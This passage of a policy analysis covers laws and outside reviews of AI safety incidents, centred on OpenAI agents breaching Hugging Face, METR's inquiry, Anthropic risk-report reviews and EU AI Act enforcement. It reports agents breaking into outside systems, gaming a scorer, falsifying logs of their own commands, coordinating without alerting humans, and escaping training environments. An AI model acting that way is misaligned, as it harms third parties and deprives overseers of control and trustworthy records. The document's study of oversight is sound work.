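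SB 53 would not have helped Australia. Without a death or injury, the breach would have fallen outside most of the law's definition of a reportable incident, as the Hugging Face breach did. Even if the breach had been reportable, the developer would have reported it confidentially to California's emergency office. That office may share reports with state and federal bodies, but the statute does not mention foreign governments, and it does not require a developer to tell the victim.

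A deadline alone might not have made OpenAI report the breach sooner. A 15-day limit would have required an earlier report if OpenAI knew about the breach in June. But if it did not notice the breach until September, the 15 days would have started only then, and the failure would have been in its monitoring. A law that punishes late reports but sets no rules for monitoring gives a company little reason to look for incidents it would rather not find.

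### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI's proposal for SB 53, which its global affairs team posted on 21 August, mainly asks California to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. It also asks for stricter cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

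This would address OpenAI's worst failure in July, when its agents attacked another company for days before it noticed. But a developer that detects a break-in can still keep it from the state if the break-in does not count as a critical safety incident. The legislature would also have to change that definition, for instance to cover any case in which a model enters someone else's systems without permission.

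Darren Kimura, the AI executive who warned about the cost to competitors, described such rules as a possible "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made much the same point to Newsom a year earlier, when it was lobbying for fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also accepted that more advanced models might need these protections.

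The monitoring duty would hurt smaller rivals less if the legislature confined it to large developers, as it did with most of SB 53's duties. A start-up would then not have to comply until it had grown. The objection that the rules hurt smaller rivals is stronger for companies just above the revenue threshold, which would have to match the security spending of much richer competitors. Exempting small developers is also risky, because an escaped agent can do the same damage regardless of its developer's revenue.

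OpenAI published its request ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August, which left almost no time to write and pass a bill. Mission Local's September account of the law mentioned no amendment. Newsom's office told the outlet that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute requires a yearly review, the first due by 1 January 2027, but the review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Department of Technology, which conducts the review, is not instructed to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident, and the emergency office cannot widen that definition by regulation.

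## The outside investigation at OpenAI and the terms of access

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face breach within days of disclosing it, although no law required the company to allow an outside investigation. Their inquiry is a useful test of voluntary scrutiny because OpenAI cooperated, and the investigators knew the technology well and published the terms they worked under.

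### Three investigators, six days

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company told the public about the breach, and began work at its offices that evening. The work was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days.

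The return visits improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team then looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This partly addresses the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues described, because the investigators could check one set of records against another, although both sets came from OpenAI.

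OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI had wiped the agents' earlier messages on 6 July, when it replaced the server they were using, and the team saw only one transcript from before then.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six asked which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded:

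- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the agents had penetrated its systems
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies

The inquiry focused on the agents rather than on OpenAI itself, and none of its seven questions covered whether the company had followed its safety framework or obeyed the law.

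METR took no fee, though it accepted free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, although OpenAI had drawn on METR's findings to write it.

### What the team learned and what it could not establish

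In July, OpenAI said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR found more than one motive. Many of the tasks were impossible, so agents given one tried to fool the scoring program. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. The scorer seemed to be the main target for about 60 of them.

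The team also found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. Yet in about 1,300 transcripts, only between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. This finding matters to any developer that hopes its agents will report each other's misconduct.

The investigators could not explain why the agents behaved this way. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their readiness to take orders from each other, but pursuing that lead was outside the inquiry's scope. The investigators also could not run the research prototype that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from trying to reproduce the behaviour.

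The agents' tampering with their logs also weakened the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had falsified the recorded result of at least one of its own commands. All the cases the team found were small, obvious experiments, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI has also said that agents broke into more of its systems after 13 July, outside the period under investigation.

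The three-person team could not read over a thousand long transcripts in six days, so it delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two sets of records. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Wider access would not have solved this problem, but more time for human reading would have helped.

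### Did OpenAI control the result?

Critics objected that the company under investigation had decided what the investigators could look at. The AI Now Institute reproduced part of a New York Times article, *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, which quoted Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, who left OpenAI in 2021. She compared AI companies with the makers of nuclear and aircraft systems, which also have intellectual property to protect but whose systems are still open to outside inspection. "I think that it can be done for A.I. providers," she said. The comparison is fair, and it shows that confidentiality alone is a poor reason for keeping inspectors out. But nuclear and aviation inspectors usually have a legal right of access, which METR lacked because it was there only by invitation.

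METR replied, in effect, that OpenAI had been generous. OpenAI had extended the visits, shared more data when the team pointed out gaps, and made no removals important to the conclusions except those noted in the report. These removals included some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, out of more than a hundred in the team's private report, so the team paraphrased some of the others.

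The record mostly supports METR on these points. OpenAI tripled the length of the investigation and handed over four times as many transcripts, which a company trying to hide the matter is unlikely to do. But the critics are right about scope. METR's statement about redactions can cover only the seven questions it was allowed to answer. Nobody was permitted to assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so there was no finding on that subject for OpenAI to delete.

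METR openly acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, a pressure that no redaction statement can capture. The investigators knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Refusing a fee removes one known source of bias (in a field experiment in India, auditors reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them), but investigators still need companies to invite them back.

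Still, in August, when the states had barely begun issuing subpoenas, the realistic alternative to METR's investigation was OpenAI's own account. Prosecutors can demand documents that METR never saw, but few could have made sense of 70,000 messages between AI agents within four weeks.

### METR's plan for root-cause investigations

METR had published a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, developers would keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against developers' or users' intentions, and would investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had reason to think that such cases were common, having documented 44 of them in May using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

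The first part of an investigation would establish what happened, much as the August inquiry did. The second would examine the cause and the developer's planned fixes, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the fixes would address it. The second part matters more for preventing a repeat, because better barriers can limit what agents reach but don't remove their tendency to break out. In September, a model escaped from another OpenAI training environment.

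| Access METR wants | What the August team had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

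The last two items would be the hardest to obtain. Training data is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and retraining a large model to test a theory is expensive. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could first give the public the basic facts. The August inquiry resembles that first stage. But a company that dislikes the first report can refuse a full investigation unless a law or contract requires one.

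### How Anthropic's reviewers fared

At Anthropic, by contrast, METR has mostly judged whether the company's own reports make a sound case that some risk is low. The practice began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Such a reviewer sees more than the public does but starts from evidence the company chose.

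METR has been willing to disagree in public. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

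Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the terms nonetheless allowed Anthropic to redact any part of their October review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto is hard for outsiders to monitor because they might never learn that a suppressed review existed.

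Anthropic gave up that veto under a new arrangement it announced on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its own risk assessments. The team has six people, who get company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026) reported in a Ukrainian article that Anthropic compared the scheme to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

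The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial requirement more easily than the operational one.

Two METR publications of 5 November show how much redaction still matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found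 most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible and even concerns safety, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR on much of the case. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, whereas three weeks earlier it had described only narrow categories.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August risk report.

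Preparing material for outside reviewers can reveal incidents that a company overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts to share with METR in August came across a batch that their first search for break-ins had missed, and found a fourth case in addition to the original three. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

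### OpenAI's later arrangements

In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) described weaknesses that outsiders had found in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but METR has not checked the fixes (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

OpenAI has since made outside assessment more regular. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it announced pilots with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilots appear much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice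 of assessors but argued that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms before starting, which will let readers compare the result with the agreement. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and review some of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

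Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. This is a serious restriction because an internal prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face. However, the full findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release. METR's August team had no guarantee that anyone with that power would read its findings.

Apollo's pilot has already produced a dispute over scope. On 5 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI confined the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement, which is a good argument for publishing terms in advance, as Transluce did.

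In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give companies such a delay so that attackers cannot exploit an unrepaired flaw. The delay makes less sense when the finding is that a company has broken a promise.

In each of the arrangements below, the reviewers could work only because the company had agreed to let them in.

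| Arrangement | Who chose the reviewer | Who paid | Who set the scope | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | OpenAI invited them | No fee; OpenAI gave computing credits | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | METR published; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Rein and Kaufman on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood each supplied one person, with OpenAI's consent | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | Covered the system only as it stood on 21 July | The full report went to OpenAI staff; METR published an account |
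| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic engaged METR | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | Limited to one section of a report Anthropic wrote | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR, with Anthropic's consent | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | The speed-up of Anthropic's research by AI | METR published; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
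| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on further access | Transluce edits; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal models stay private |

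## The EU AI Act and the office that enforces it

METR and the other outside reviewers could examine OpenAI and Anthropic only on terms the companies accepted, but the European Commission does not need the companies' consent. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers, demand their documents and examine their models. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. By early December, the office had sent the two companies formal questions, and Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing its first formal cases.

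### What the Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for model developers cover general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks.

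Any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, has four extra duties under Article 55. It must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

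These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

The duties bind a company regardless of its own safety framework, but their wording is broad. The Act does not define "adequate" cybersecurity or specify how far a company must reduce a risk.

### What the Code of Practice adds

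The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others must show compliance another way.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. When it releases a model, it also sends the office a report describing its tests and why it considers the risks acceptable. The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul pledge and SB 53, but a regulator can now read its full reasoning and question it.

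The public sees less, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral, for example, had published no framework by mid-2026 but may have given one to the AI Office.

The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the whole process. It can also go ahead without them if it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none who were qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

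SB 53, by contrast, only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties. Even so, the second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few qualified evaluators. The company also chooses its own evaluators.

The Code's deadlines for first reporting a serious incident run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
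|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The second row covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, so it would include the Hugging Face breach, which California's reporting rule did not cover. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so the Code would have required a first report by about 25 July.

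Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta signed none of it but still has to obey the Act. Christoph notes that the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information, which gives companies a reason to sign.

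### The Commission's powers

The Commission's powers become more intrusive in stages. Under Article 91, it can require a company to hand over the documents the Act makes the company keep and any other information needed to check compliance.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its Scientific Panel, a body of outside experts. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access the company gives its own employees.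 It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

The Commission has much more power than METR had at OpenAI in August, when METR could not run the research prototype behind most of the attack. The Commission could order OpenAI to provide access to a model that the Act covers, although OpenAI might dispute whether the Act covers a prototype.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability or make the company withdraw the model from the EU market. If a company offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

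Such a settlement could turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. Under OpenAI's November rules, for example, frontier training will run without live internet access. OpenAI can drop that rule whenever it likes, but it could no longer do so freely if it offered the rule as a commitment and the Commission made it binding. The Commission can reopen a case if a company breaks its commitments, or if incomplete or misleading information led the Commission to close the case.

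The Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that a company has broken the Act. This makes the slow pace of ordinary cases less worrying in an emergency, provided the Commission learns about the danger in time.

### How large a fine could be

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher amount when turnover exceeds €500 million.

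| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

If a breach had a 10 percent chance of being punished, a €300 million fine would deter any breach worth less than €30 million to the company, while a $1 million fine under SB 53 would deter only those worth less than $100,000.

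The Commission may impose much less than the maximum. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine has to reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in at most 50 pages plus annexes. It can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

Time limits are unlikely to give a company much protection from fines. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

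### Who does the work

The AI Office has few people for this job. In July, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams. About half were in two teams, with 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gave a similar count in June. The Commission does not appear to have published newer figures.

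The Commission has asked for 38 more posts to handle enforcement, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, an AI policy nonprofit, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. If every new post went to model supervision and both existing teams worked on nothing else, the total would be 110.

The office has other work. Before the EU adopted its 2026 amendments to the Act, Christoph warned that they would also make the office responsible for many AI products that developers build on their own models, and for AI in the largest online platforms.

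Staff numbers are a crude measure, because only a few companies build the most capable models. A team of 38 specialists could closely watch five or six companies, but not while also reading incident reports and supporting several court cases. METR's three investigators spent six days on one incident.

The Scientific Panel gives the office more expertise. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 independent members, most of them academics, who serve for two years at a time. On 9 October it held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control and on how far developers can still monitor their models. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without an open competition.

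The Commission's independence rules could narrow its choice of experts. When it appoints one, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. One panel member, Hjalmar Wijk, helped lead METR's investigation at OpenAI. Few people know more about that incident, but METR worked there under an agreement with the company and accepted free computing credits from it. The rules do not automatically exclude someone in that position, but they force the Commission to weigh relevant experience against independence, which often conflict in such a small field.

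### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September), not two earlier episodes.

In one, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. In the other, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers disclosed the RubyGems episode in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this, and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

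OpenAI may not have had to file a serious incident report. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but a failed attempt to exploit a flaw may not count as one. The German website is a stronger case for reporting because agents took control of someone else's site, though OpenAI could argue that the damage was too small to be serious.

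OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly. It reported the most severe incident and left out the other two. But minor incidents can be early signs of a major one. OpenAI's agents were already using an outsider's website to exchange messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed and reported this at the time, the AI Office could have asked before the attack how the company was containing its agents.

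In early September, before the RubyGems story came out, the Commission had publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. It could do more by setting a precise rule, such as requiring companies to report every case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, however little damage it does.

### Two rounds of questions

Some reports date the Commission's first use of its new powers to August, and others to October. The most likely explanation is that they describe different rounds of requests, in which case both dates are right.

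In late August, Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that she did not name the companies that received them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close talks with them.

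The October requests concerned the summer's break-ins. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The power to demand answers matters because it let the office insist on more than the companies had volunteered.

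*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the questions in more detail in late November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These may have been follow-up questions or a later account of the October ones.

Press reports of the October round mention only OpenAI and Anthropic, although a Meta model had also broken into a company's systems during a test. If the Commission meant to examine companies outside the Code more closely, there is no visible sign here that it has done so.

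On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A formal case would face a timing problem because the break-ins at Hugging Face, RubyGems and the German website all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines took effect. OpenAI's duties already applied, but it could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date. The Commission could answer that failing to report an incident is a breach that continues until the company files the report. Fining OpenAI for a false or incomplete answer to the October questions would avoid the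 problem, because the answer would be a new offence after that date.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies may have a more basic defence. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He said its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and he thought it was a stretch to treat an escape as putting a model into service. This argument applies especially well to OpenAI's prototype, because the company never intended to release it.

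The exemption also has a practical justification. Developers need to test what dangerous models can do before releasing them. If every failed test could lead to a fine, a company might run fewer tests or disclose less about the results.

The Commission says the exemption does not protect a company once the effects of a test reach the EU market. An official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects that market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and according to Euronews the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This is a good argument for having such a rule, but Article 2(8) refers to whether a model is on the market, not to where a test has effects.

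The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development". That word might seem to have no purpose if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, an argument that relies on similar reasoning.

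But the word could also have a narrower meaning. A developer might have to deal with dangers that arose in training, such as a hidden flaw, only once the model is on sale, and not be answerable for the training itself. On this reading, Article 55 is consistent with the exemption, and the Act does not cover an escape by an unreleased model.

The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exclusion is unlikely to help the Commission much, even though the attack hit a real company's servers. The Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not set out to test its agents on Hugging Face.

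On the wording alone, the companies have the stronger case where a model had not been released, especially if nobody planned to release it. Their defence is weaker for any model already on sale when it took part in a test. OpenAI's defence is also harder to make because it reported the Hugging Face breach under the Act, though a company can report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

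If the companies are right, the Act has a serious gap. The models a developer tests internally are often more capable than those it sells, and they may not yet have the safeguards it adds before release. The EU could close the gap by amending the Act, but that would take time. Until then, the Court of Justice would have the final say on what the existing text means.

### Talking first or punishing early

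The European Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it describes as a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office had been holding these talks for a year before August, and the Commission said it would continue them and use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

This makes sense for a small office applying new rules. A company can explain its systems to officials who are still learning about them, and the office can ask for a fix without first proving that the company broke the law. A formal case takes staff away from work on other companies and may end in years of litigation. The research exemption also gives the Commission a reason to choose its first case carefully, since a loss could weaken its authority over testing for a long time.

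However, outsiders cannot tell what the talks achieve. A year of talks did not prevent the summer's break-ins, and OpenAI did not report two incidents. The office also found the voluntary documents insufficient, which is another sign that friendly contact has limits.

Civil-society groups want the Commission to move faster. Before the powers took effect, researchers and organisations urged it in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

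Another open letter, which Uuk summarised in November, called on EU leaders to back the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own statements about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. The second request is more important because a fine is hard to defend in court if the Commission cannot show independently what a company did.

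Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that early action can work without immediate fines. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic by January, it will have acted within Touzet's six months.

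Any large fine on an American company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would also risk retaliation from the US. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Fear of retaliation could make the Commission reluctant to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, which would weaken the deterrent. Binding commitments might cause less friction, because they would change how the companies test their models without taking money from them.

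The political risk may have eased since the summer. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. The Federal Trade Commission also sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. That makes it harder for Washington to dismiss a European investigation of similar incidents as an attack on American business.

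## Government testing institutes: expertise without power to compel

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model but has few people to examine it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has many experienced testers, but no British law requires developers to show them anything.

### A hundred experts and no right of entry

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. It has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its mission, budget or name. In 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

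AISI's resources are growing. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By October 2026 it had over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* by Britain's AI minister (Narayan, 2026). That is more than twice as many people as the AI Office has on its safety team. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI. With that money, AISI could pay for the computing in an inquiry like METR's at OpenAI without the company's help.

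The same package included a government biosecurity laboratory, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits don't go to AISI, but they give the government a financial reason to stay on good terms with two companies that AISI tests.

In the same speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. There were four inspectors for thousands of mills, but the Factory Act let them enter a mill without the owner's permission and punish offences. AISI has more than 100 experts, but it cannot enter a developer's premises without permission or punish offences.

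### Access by agreement

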